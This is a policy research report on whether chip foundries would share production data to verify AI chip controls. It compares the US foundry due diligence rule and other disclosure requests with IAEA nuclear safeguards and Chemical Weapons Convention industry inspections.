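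This evidence is limited. The applications are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how exact the yield figures were or whether officials accepted a range. The figures were also forecasts, mostly for plants that weren't yet running. A forecast for a 4-nanometre line in Arizona is a good clue to TSMC's yields on the same process in Taiwan, but it doesn't give a verifier the count of finished dies they need.

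### The foundry due diligence rule

The third request came after a failure of export controls. The Reuters journalist Alper reports that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had chips made at TSMC that later turned up in AI processors marketed by Huawei, which is under heavy US sanctions. Sophgo may have ordered millions of these chips, according to a Senate Banking Committee statement (2026).

BIS's answer was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the foundry due diligence rule. Under it, a foundry or packager must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip and needs an export licence. As first issued, the rule allowed three ways to overcome the presumption:

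- The US government has approved the chip's designer, or the designer meets the conditions for "authorised" status.
- The foundry has the chip packaged outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and confirms that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on a US government list confirms the transistor count. The original list had 24 names, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE.

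BIS counts transistors partly because of commercial confidentiality. The agency noted that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, and that even a foundry that opened the file might struggle to work out the chip's performance. BIS therefore chose measures that don't require the file. The foundry knows which process it used, and it can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the process's transistor density.

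Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. A die of 180 square millimetres then has about 18 billion, well below the limit. If a packager joins two of these dies, the package has about 36 billion and exceeds the limit. The foundry that made the dies can't know this unless the packager tells it, which is why the rule needs a statement from the packager.

#### What the quarterly report contains

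Section 743.9 of the export regulations, which the rule added, requires foundries to report to BIS every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers. The 2025 text has the following fields:

| Field | What BIS learns | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry's name and address | Who is reporting | None |
| Designer's name, address and contact | Who ordered the chips | High if the product is unannounced |
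| Customer-vetting form | Warning signs about the customer, and how the foundry resolved them | Mostly the customer's ownership and conduct |
| Designer and product names, with model number if known | Which chips the foundry sold | Product mix |
| Quantity sold in the quarter | Sales of each controlled chip to that designer | High for a small designer with one product |

The vetting form has 21 yes-or-no questions. Several are about whether the company is real, such as whether it lacks a website, has an invalid address or describes its business in a way that public records contradict. Others are about whether the company's name, address, managers or owners match entries on US lists of restricted parties. The last group covers odd transactions, such as a customer overpaying or placing an order too large for a business of its size. The foundry must investigate any unresolved "yes" before it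 goes ahead.

None of these fields gives a yield, wafer count, price, amount of scrap or capacity allocation. They don't identify the designer's customers either, though the form includes some information about end use. The quantity is ambiguous because foundries often sell whole wafers, and section 743.9 doesn't explain whether they should then count every die or only the working ones. For the invented order of 10,000 wafers, the answer could be 600,000 or 420,000 dies. BIS couldn't reconcile either number with production without other records.

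The larger gap is that foundries need not report sales to approved designers. The original list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Tesla. Since Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon take nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, the quarterly reports probably cover only a percent or two of the accelerators that TSMC makes.

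Even that share should shrink after 13 April 2026. The law firm WSGR explains that from then on, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. After that, it has either joined the exempt list or lost its authorised status, and in either case the foundry no longer has to report on it under section 743.9. The reporting duty therefore works as a temporary check on new designers and has never provided a full count of AI chips.

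This makes sense for catching another company like Sophgo, since Nvidia is not suspected of being a front for Huawei. It does little to catch diversion further down the supply chain, where a distributor resells genuine Nvidia accelerators. The reports would also omit almost all the chips that a verifier of an international production cap would want to count.

A designer that applies for approval has to describe its ownership and any links with governments or armed forces, list the advanced chips it expects to design and their performance, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. But the agencies chose the first 33 designers themselves, using public sources and information the government already held, and BIS promised to contact them afterwards. Most of the industry's largest customers therefore seem to have received their exemption without providing any new figures.

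#### Did the industry object?

In March 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the American industry's revenue, sent BIS nine pages of comments. It asked for exemptions for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, for a foundry's own test chips and for wafers that carry several customers' prototypes. It asked BIS not to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the manufacturing process run evenly. It also wanted approval to cover companies' subsidiaries. It did not object in these comments to the quarterly report, the vetting form or the disclosure of customers' names.

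That silence is weaker evidence than it may seem. The association speaks for many companies whose orders are exempt, and the small foreign designers that the reports would name had much less influence on it. Foundries could also raise concerns with BIS privately. Still, the silence contrasts sharply with 2021, when companies and governments in Asia complained about a request for customers' names. The new duty was narrower, and a foundry that ignored it could break export law.

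One of the association's complaints does concern information sharing, though between companies. Some foundries needed a statement from a packager before they could ship wafers to it. The packager would have had to vouch for a finished product it hadn't yet received, and the association said packagers couldn't do that accurately without technical details from the foundry. A verifier that wants foundries' and packagers' records to match will run into the same problem if the companies don't normally share such details.

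#### Protection and enforcement

American law protects the reports quite well from public disclosure. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department must withhold information that companies are required to report, as well as licence applications and evidence from investigations, unless the secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Under a separate criminal law, the federal Trade Secrets Act, officials who leak companies' secrets face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs.

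The protection is weaker inside the government. The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can request the information, although the committee can't publish confidential material unless it finds that secrecy would be against the national interest. The law also allows agencies to share information for enforcement. A Taiwanese foundry can't veto any of this. The delivery method isn't very reassuring either, since the rule lets foundries email their reports.

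BIS doesn't publish the reports it receives, so it is unclear how many there have been. For a long time it was also unclear whether BIS was enforcing the foundry rule. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, and the foundry rule relied on that requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not clarify how much of the foundry rule still applied.

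The administration had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* added to the confusion by reporting that the announcement was about the foundry rule. As John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in August 2026, the actual uncertainty was whether foundries still had to do the prescribed checks before shipping unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China.

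In June 2026 two senators, one from each party, urged the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026). In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren told Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that the loophole in the foundry rule remained open, in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee. Her office complained that Kessler had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. Six quarterly deadlines passed between the May 2025 announcement and November 2026. TSMC may well have met them all, but nobody outside the company and the government could tell.

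#### What changed in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Most of it is about Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. It also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule and rewrote the presumption that foundries and packagers face.

이 (2026) gives the clearest account of the rewriting in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean trade newspaper. Designers can no longer rely on transistor counts if they or their ultimate parents are based in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same now applies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. For these designers, neither the foundry's own check nor an approved packager's statement will overcome the presumption. They need approved or authorised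 status, or the foundry needs a licence. 이 explains that the purpose is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a shell company in South-East Asia and splitting a design into chips that each fall below the transistor limit.

BIS dealt with evasion mainly by refusing to rely on the companies' own checks, and much less by asking foundries for more production data. This still affects what companies disclose. A designer in Singapore with no Chinese parent now has a strong reason to seek approval, which involves providing ownership details and undergoing on-site reviews. A company headquartered in China can't join the approved list, so its foundry has to apply for a licence. The application normally identifies the parties, the product, the quantity, the value and the intended use, so the US government would learn more about that order than it would have through section 743.9.

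The rule contains another exchange of information for access. Chips going to the five newly listed countries now need a licence. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt, but only if the exporter files reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

TSMC quickly halted affected Chinese orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences, according to two people familiar with its decision cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers could generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, provided the chips had no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules and doesn't comment on market rumours. Samsung reportedly suspended some shipments too. The pause could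 also affect chips for phones, televisions and cars, according to the headline of Morales's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (2026), because the presumption depends on the process and not on what the chip is for.

TSMC's internal guidance also calls for closer checks on where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, which companies package their chips and how the chips will be shipped. These checks cover orders through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. Several of these details go beyond the BIS vetting form, so TSMC is building up a file on its customers' supply chains that no government has yet asked it to submit. The file would be very useful to a future verifier, but customers would be alarmed if TSMC handed it over.

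### China's rare-earth licences

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. China dominates the processing of these metals, and manufacturers of cars, motors, electronics and weapons had few other suppliers. The Chinese seller applies for the licence, but the application must identify the foreign buyer and show how it will use the material.

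The Ministry of Commerce officially requires documents such as the sales contract and proof of the end user and end use. But several foreign companies told the Financial Times in June 2025 that officials had also asked for production details and confidential customer lists, sometimes with photographs of products and factories. An Italian loudspeaker maker said it had supplied pictures of its production line and information about its customers because its application would not have progressed otherwise.

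This evidence comes from the companies, which had good reason to complain, and demands seem to have varied from case to case. Still, the accounts are detailed and similar enough to be believable. The route the documents take is also a problem, because a buyer may have to give its production data to a Chinese supplier before the data reaches an official, and that supplier could be competing with it in finished magnets or motors.

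The magnet buyers had much less bargaining power than TSMC. A factory that runs out of magnets stops within weeks, and a buyer can't easily verify what a foreign government does with its customer list. In October 2025 China announced that it would review case by case any exports of rare earths for making chips at 14 nanometres or below. That would have put leading chipmakers and their equipment suppliers in the same position. Beijing suspended the measure in November as part of a trade truce, so it is not known what TSMC would have disclosed to keep its plants supplied.

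### Which data moved, and to whom

| Request | Cost of refusing | What moved | What did not | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 questionnaire | A threat of compulsion | Inventories, demand and bottlenecks, often by category | TSMC's and reportedly Samsung's customer details | US Commerce Department; findings to other governments |
| CHIPS Act application | Loss of a grant | Forecasts that were meant to include yields, prices and utilisation | Continuing counts of actual output | US Commerce Department |
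| Foundry due diligence rule | Loss of lawful sales | Due every quarter: names, products and quantities for authorised designers | Sales to approved designers; yields and wafer counts | BIS |
| Rare-earth licences | Loss of an essential input | By companies' accounts, customer lists, production details and photographs | Varies by case | Chinese Ministry of Commerce, sometimes through a supplier |

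The consequences of refusing explain these results better than the sensitivity of the data does. TSMC wouldn't name its customers to a friendly government that offered confidentiality and had only threatened to compel disclosure. Much smaller manufacturers gave their customer lists to a government they distrusted because they needed the magnets. When companies say a figure is impossible to share, they often mean that they don't yet have enough incentive to share it.

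But pressure affects how truthfully companies answer as well as whether they answer. A company that complies only to keep its supplies has a motive to disclose as little as possible, and the Chinese ministry probably can't check a production figure from an Italian factory. Companies filling in the CHIPS spreadsheet had more reason to be accurate, since the profit-sharing terms penalised forecasts that were too gloomy. None of the four requests involved comparing one company's figures with another's at each stage from wafer to finished chip.

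The prospects for sharing production data are fairly good for national export-control enforcement. The United States can already require foundries to report names and quantities, and a statute protects that information. It lacks reports on the largest designers because BIS chose to exempt them, so it could close most of that gap by shortening the list of exempt designers. Sharing data to verify an international production cap has much less precedent. There is no public record of a foundry regularly giving measured yields or die counts to any government, let alone a rival one.

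## How do nuclear inspectors check commercial plants without taking their secrets?

Nuclear companies, unlike foundries, routinely give production figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states aren't using civilian nuclear material to make weapons. This system is known as safeguards. In June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Its staff made more than 3,000 field checks in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

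Inspectors see most of a plant's production figures, which they must keep confidential, but little of its technology. This arrangement works well for nuclear plants but less well for chip plants, because foundries guard their production figures too.

### How the accounts work

A plant's operator records all receipts, shipments and stocks of nuclear material and reports them to its government, which passes the reports to the IAEA. Once a year the operator takes a full inventory and inspectors check it. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock, should come to zero, much like the balance for dies. The IAEA calls any remainder "material unaccounted for".

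The remainder is rarely zero, because operators weigh uranium instead of counting it, and some sticks to the insides of pipes. The agency therefore has to decide how much missing material matters. Its unit is the significant quantity, which the IAEA (2024) defines as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded.

For uranium, the amount depends on enrichment, the process that raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and most reactor fuel contains up to 5%. Uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives the agency's goals for both kinds. For low-enriched uranium, the agency aims for a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235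 within a year. For highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect the undeclared production of 25 kilograms within a month, with "high confidence".

These goals determine how many items inspectors have to measure. Boyer and colleagues use this approximation:

**sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/m))**

N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and m is the number of items an operator would have to falsify to get a significant quantity. In an invented example, a store holds 100 containers, each with 15 kilograms of uranium-235, and an operator would have to empty five of them to get a significant quantity. An inspector who accepts a 50% chance of missing this has to measure 13 containers, and one who accepts only a 10% chance has to measure 37.

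At centrifuge plants, the IAEA aims to have every receipt and shipment available for checking and to verify at least 20% of the flow, picked at random, according to its *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*. Inspectors often use the operator's scales, which they can test with sealed weights. They also take radiation readings and send samples to a laboratory.

No published chip proposal has an equally precise goal for missing accelerators, with a deadline and a chance of success.

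### Who may see a plant's figures

The IAEA's standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons follows a model from the early 1970s, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. Paragraph 5 of the model obliges the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It also forbids the agency to publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. The agency may give specific information to staff who need it for safeguards work and to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, but only as far as the agency's duties require. It may also publish summaries if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

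An older set of safeguards rules, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), also binds individual staff, who may disclose a secret only to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has authorised to have it for their safeguards duties. The agency's annual public statement gives totals and conclusions about states, not the output of each plant. Baker notes that, for 2021, the agency said it was still evaluating whether 60 of 132 states had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

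Those 132 states had also accepted the Additional Protocol. Its model text, INFCIRC/540, dates from 1997 and is a response to Iraq, which had run a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. The protocol gives inspectors access to many more places, so it needed stronger protection for secrets. Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access for any of these reasons:

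- to stop the spread of information that would help someone make nuclear weapons;
- to meet safety or security requirements;
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

The arrangements must still let the agency do what it needs to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. For example, a company can cover a machine, but if the cover prevents the inspector from answering a question, the company and its government must offer another way to answer it. Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a strict system for protecting secrets, with rules for handling them, conditions in employment contracts and procedures for breaches. The version published by the UK Government (2024) also limits the frequency and intensity of inspections to the minimum consistent with stronger safeguards.

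### The dispute over centrifuge plants

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules move outwards. Operators connect many centrifuges in a cascade, and each stage raises the enrichment a little. Centrifuge design largely determines how cheaply a company can enrich uranium, so Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, has a commercial reason to keep its designs secret.

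The same designs can help a state make weapons. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. Letting inspectors from many countries study the machines would give this knowledge another way to spread. But an operator could make highly enriched uranium by rearranging the pipes in a cascade hall, and an inspector who never goes in can't rule that out.

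*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) recounts how disagreements, especially over access to sensitive areas, held up a common approach to inspections for more than a decade. The project ran from November 1980 to March 1983 and brought together the United States, Japan, Australia, the three Urenco states, the IAEA and Euratom, which inspects nuclear material in Europe. Even the Urenco partners had trouble agreeing. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with inspectors for the plant at Almelo.

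The settlement set different rules for the cascade halls and the rest of the plant. Outside the halls, inspectors would make 12 to 15 routine visits a year to check the accounts. Inside, they would make 4 to 12 visits a year, sometimes without warning, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. That is long enough to cover sensitive equipment and find an escort, but presumably too short to re-pipe a cascade and remove the evidence. These numbers applied to plants with an enrichment capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year.

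Inspectors look for unrecorded pipes, changed connections and places where someone could feed in or withdraw uranium. They don't need to know how the rotors work. The IAEA suggests fixed inspection routes from which inspectors can see the pipes but not the proprietary technology. It would allow curtains or covers only where restricting access doesn't protect the secret well enough. The most sensitive design papers can stay at the plant, in a store sealed by both the IAEA and the state. INFCIRC/153 also lets a state draw a separate accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without watching the step.

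Operators sometimes hide parts of documents too. A partly redacted inspection record from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, shows that the nuclear company BWXT agreed to give the IAEA its operators' run sheets if needed, with some information blanked out. An inspector who accepts such a document has to be sure that the blanks don't cover the number being checked.

The Hexapartite approach had a serious gap. An operator could bring in undeclared natural uranium, enrich it to an ordinary level and take the product away. The accounts would still balance because they would include neither the feed nor the product. The project didn't address this, and the IAEA only began to tackle it in earnest in 2005, according to Boyer and colleagues. A foundry that ran undeclared wafers would be doing the same thing.

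### Sealed declarations and surprise visits

One method is the "mailbox" declaration. Each day the operator enters its receipts, production and shipments into a tamper-resistant computer that belongs to the inspectors, and can't change an entry afterwards. The operator keeps the declared items on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at random times, open the mailbox, and compare the entries with the items.

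Random inspections allow inspectors to draw conclusions about items they never saw. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, by Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), gives three conditions for this. Every item must have a chance of being selected, the operator must declare its contents before knowing whether inspectors will pick it, and nobody may alter it between selection and measurement.

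Fishbone and colleagues tested the idea in 1993 at a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina that made reactor fuel. The mailbox was an ordinary desktop computer, sealed with its keyboard inside an aluminium box so that Westinghouse staff could add data only by floppy disk. They also faxed the data to Vienna. Over six months the computer recorded about 2,700 transactions involving some 1,000 fuel assemblies, the bundles of fuel rods that go into a reactor.

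IAEA inspectors made eight unannounced visits. According to a later paper on the trial, *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, they came straight from Canada, where the agency has an office, on most of these visits. They needed about three hours on average to identify the assemblies they would check. About 160 assemblies were in stock at each visit, and about 24 of these were still within the planned holding period. Inspectors gave about three of the 24 a gamma-ray check and took more precise measurements of about two with a neutron detector.

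Staff reported promptly. They entered about 80% of assemblies made after February on the day after production and another 15% after three days, usually because of a weekend. There were discrepancies between the mailbox, the plant's stock lists and the items themselves. Fishbone and colleagues attribute these to movement within the plant, software limitations, items that inspectors couldn't reach, and data errors. Inspectors had to consult source documents and Westinghouse staff to understand the discrepancies.

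It was harder to hold the assemblies in storage for the planned time, which was seven days until June and four days in July and August. The plant didn't keep to either because of its operational needs. About 20% of the assemblies that left storage had been there for four days or less, and about 40% for seven days or less. The trial showed that the procedure was practical at a working plant, but it didn't test whether inspectors could detect cheating, because Westinghouse was cooperating and nobody planted a false entry.

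A shorter holding time requires more inspections. For a medium-sized centrifuge plant and a 50% chance of detection, Boyer and colleagues calculated these combinations:

| Random inspections a year | Holding time |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days |
| 10 | 20 days |
| 14 | 14 days |
| 18 | 11 days |

They also worked out how often inspectors would have to visit to find undeclared production. If an operator secretly used 20% of such a plant's capacity, it would need about 19 days to make a significant quantity. Over a year with 351 days on which it might try this, the chance that at least one of *r* random visits falls within those 19 days is:

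**1 − (1 − 19/351)^r**

Thirteen visits raise the chance to just over 50%. Boyer and colleagues proposed 14 random visits and one annual inventory to cover this risk as well as the ordinary accounts. At the time, inspectors visited some plants 17 to 21 times a year but had no means of detecting undeclared low-enriched uranium. Better timing could therefore make inspections more effective and less disruptive.

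### Leaks and costs

In 1998 the IAEA stated that there had been no substantiated case of an unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information since 1970, and no complaint about one from any government under safeguards. Baker quotes this as evidence that the precautions work. It is encouraging, but the agency was judging its own record, and an operator might never find out that a competitor had seen its figures. Since then, Iran has repeatedly accused the agency of letting confidential information reach the press and hostile states, though its complaints are mostly about national security rather than commercial harm.

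The precautions reflect a fear of industrial espionage by inspectors. Baker cites an IAEA historian who wrote that states had this fear and still do. The states that objected were those with the most to lose commercially. Japan pushed for especially strict secrecy rules when states negotiated the standard agreement, and large uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining.

A worldwide inspectorate is expensive. The IAEA (2020) reported that it had about 275 inspectors and more than 900 safeguards staff, and that its budget wasn't keeping pace with its workload. By June 2025 it owned some 55,600 pieces of safeguards equipment, which had cost more than €259 million. It expects that from the late 2020s, replacement costs will exceed past contributions. Sending data from cameras and sensors to its offices saves inspectors some trips, but companies then have to trust the connection as well as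 the inspectors.

Inspectors need access to a site, however much equipment they have. In February 2026 the agency stopped all field verification in Iran because of the military conflict there. By June it had carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, and none at other declared facilities in that reporting period, according to the IAEA (2026). An international system for counting chips would depend heavily on Taiwan, and a conflict over the island could stop inspections just when other states most wanted to know where the chips were going.

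### What would carry over to chips

Chips are easier to count than uranium because a die doesn't stick to a pipe or change weight in the cold, and any missing accelerator is a whole object with a serial number. The weak point is still wafer test, where a foundry could log good dies as failures.

A mailbox could help there. The foundry would lodge each wafer's test results before it knew which wafers inspectors would choose, and keep the wafers uncut for an agreed time. Inspectors would then retest a random sample of the rejected dies. (A cryptographic commitment could do the work of the sealed computer.)

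Suppose the foundry with the invented order of 600,000 dies reports a yield of 70% when the true yield is 80%. It would be hiding 60,000 good dies among 180,000 reported rejects, and retesting ten of those rejects would expose it about 98% of the time. If only 3,000 of the 180,000 were good, inspectors would have to retest about 140 for a 90% chance of finding one.

This would be far less work than testing everything, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as a working die, because designers often sell partly defective dies as cheaper products. Inspectors would also need the designer's test program, or would have to trust the foundry to run it honestly. Holding $185 million of wafers for two weeks would cost about $0.7 million in interest at 10% a year, but a customer waiting for scarce accelerators would care more about the delay. Similarly, Westinghouse couldn't reliably spare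 its fuel assemblies for even four days.

Surprise visits might work better at foundries than at centrifuge plants, because an advanced wafer takes roughly three months to make. If undeclared wafers were in a plant for 90 of 351 days, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of three random visits took place while they were there. But the inspector would still have to recognise those wafers among many thousands of others.

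Chip plants also change products much more often. An enrichment plant makes much the same material for decades, so the Hexapartite negotiators could spend more than two years on one type of plant. A large foundry makes thousands of products, and Nvidia brings out new accelerators every year or two. An agreement would therefore need general rules for wafers and dies, and a quick way to decide whether a new design counts as an AI chip.

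The nuclear rules for equipment factories are perhaps a closer comparison than the rules for uranium, because centrifuges, like AI accelerators, are complex products that can be counted one by one. The *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), which also covers other EU states without nuclear weapons, requires governments to describe the "scale of operations" at listed manufacturers, including makers of centrifuge parts, but not to account for every part. Nuclear inspectors have settled for much less information about centrifuge production than a chip verifier would want about chips.

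Baker made an early case for the nuclear comparison in 2023, arguing that with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had already managed. States let inspectors and cameras near centrifuges, and the United States and Russia let each other count warheads under soft covers. Baker was thinking mainly of secrets in data centres, and noted only briefly that similar worries could arise about chip-making machines.

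Nuclear inspections set a strong precedent for protecting a foundry's process recipes. A foundry could use covers and fixed routes to hide its machine settings from inspectors, just as Urenco hides its rotors. But these measures can't hide the foundry's yield, because inspectors could work it out from the count itself. Under the nuclear system, the only protection for that figure would be trusting the agency's staff to keep it secret. A foundry would also want to know who sat on the agency's board, since an exception like the one in INFCIRC/153 could let a rival government see specific figures.

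States also had a reason to accept nuclear inspections, because safeguards gave them access to reactors, fuel and technology that suppliers would otherwise refuse to sell. Countries that buy accelerators might similarly accept checks on their data centres in return for chips. But TSMC is a seller, and Taiwan already has the technology, so TSMC would need a different incentive, such as continued access to American customers and Dutch chipmaking machines.

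States without nuclear weapons also worried that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. Baker reports that offers by nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants were critical in easing this fear. A chip agreement that opened TSMC's plants but not those of Intel or SMIC would raise the same objection.

Taiwan's disputed status may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Taiwan isn't a member of the IAEA, but the agency applies safeguards there and mentions it in a footnote to its count of 191 states.

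A government could use the mailbox system to enforce its own export controls without international inspectors. BIS could require companies to lodge production records as a condition of a licence and check a few at random, with prosecution as a further deterrent. Verification between rival states would also need international inspectors.

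## Why did chemical makers accept inspections when drug makers resisted them?

Governments supervised nuclear plants closely from the start. International inspectors also visit ordinary private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients for these weapons also go into pesticides, medicines and plastics, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks plants that make or use them.

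American chemical companies helped to write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). American drug companies fought similar visits under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected them in 2001. But drug makers didn't oppose all inspections, and their trade association, PhRMA, supported the CWC, according to a White House fact sheet, *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Much of the difference comes from what trade secrets inspectors could learn in each kind of plant, and what evidence of weapons work they could hope to find there.

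### How the chemical industry changed its mind

In the 1920s, part of the American chemical industry lobbied successfully against ratifying the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report for the US Congress, traces the industry's later change of position to public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War, which convinced companies that military work was bad for their image. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of American capacity, began to support negotiations for a worldwide ban. American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no weapons sales to lose, and the CMA preferred helping to write a treaty to having to accept one written without its input.

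Executives from ten companies met American officials regularly. At a 1989 conference in Canberra, diplomats met companies that accounted for about 95% of world production. Trade associations from several countries later advised the negotiators in Geneva.

In June 1991 these associations asked for wider inspections, with random checks at any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, because the existing plan covered mainly Western plants. The wider checks would make cheating harder and spread the burden over more competitors. The negotiators accepted part of the proposal. The US government, which had liked the idea at first, backed away from it because it might open sensitive military sites to inspectors.

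The CMA also tested the draft rules in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC* quotes the CMA as saying "we helped write the provisions".

In return, the companies got high thresholds, short visits with advance notice, and exemptions for oil refineries and makers of plastics and explosives. They also protected their exports, since the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. The CMA estimated that American companies would risk losing $500–600 million in yearly trade if the United States didn't join. That equals only about 1% of the industry's exports, then $60 billion a year, and the CMA had backed a ban long before ratification was in doubt. So the trade penalty was probably more useful for persuading senators than the industry.

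Some businesses still objected. Senator Jesse Helms complained that the Chemical Manufacturers Association spoke for 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 (Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). The administration expected about 2,000 plant sites to file declarations, more than 90% of them on a short form.

### Thresholds and ranges

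The treaty puts chemicals on three lists, called schedules, according to how close they are to a weapon and how much industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and their nearest ingredients, which have almost no commercial use. The main rules for the other groups are:

| Chemicals | Yearly amount that a plant must declare | Yearly amount that allows routine inspections | Notice | Longest visit | How the plant reports output |
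|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | Exact amounts |
| Schedule 3: wide commercial use | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | Ranges |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | Ranges |

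The ranges are wide. For Schedule 3 they are 30–200 tonnes, 200–1,000, 1,000–10,000, 10,000–100,000 and above 100,000. The last group has only three: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000–10,000 and above 10,000. William Reinsch, then in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, told senators that plants in this group wouldn't have to name the chemicals they made on the American form, so it would reveal nothing about product mix. A competitor could probably guess the right range from the size of the plant.

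Ranges are good enough here because inspectors mainly look for something that shouldn't be there, such as a Schedule 1 chemical, rather than trying to account for every tonne. Companies have to report exact amounts for Schedule 2 chemicals, where quantities matter more.

A cap on chip production would need exact amounts too. If the foundry in the invented example reported its 420,000 good dies as "100,000 to 1 million", it could hide another 60,000 without leaving the range. But ranges might suit the foundry's other products, such as phone processors, because a verifier only needs to know that none of them are accelerators.

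Governments also report national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. These protect a company less well if it is the country's only producer.

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, 169 of them at plants in the table's last group. With roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection, the average plant could expect a visit about once in 20 years. A chip verifier would have far fewer sites to cover and could visit each one much more often, so each company would bear a heavier burden.

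### What happens to the secrets

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the organisation to require only the minimum information it needs. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (1997) has three grades of confidential information: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. The grade depends partly on how much a leak could damage a company and how much it could help somebody else, according to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008). Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

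In one respect, these rules protect company data less than the nuclear ones do. Each member state can see the others' declarations to judge for itself whether they are complying. A rival government can therefore learn a company's exact Schedule 2 tonnage, though it must treat the figure as confidential. A chip foundry would have good reason to resist such sharing.

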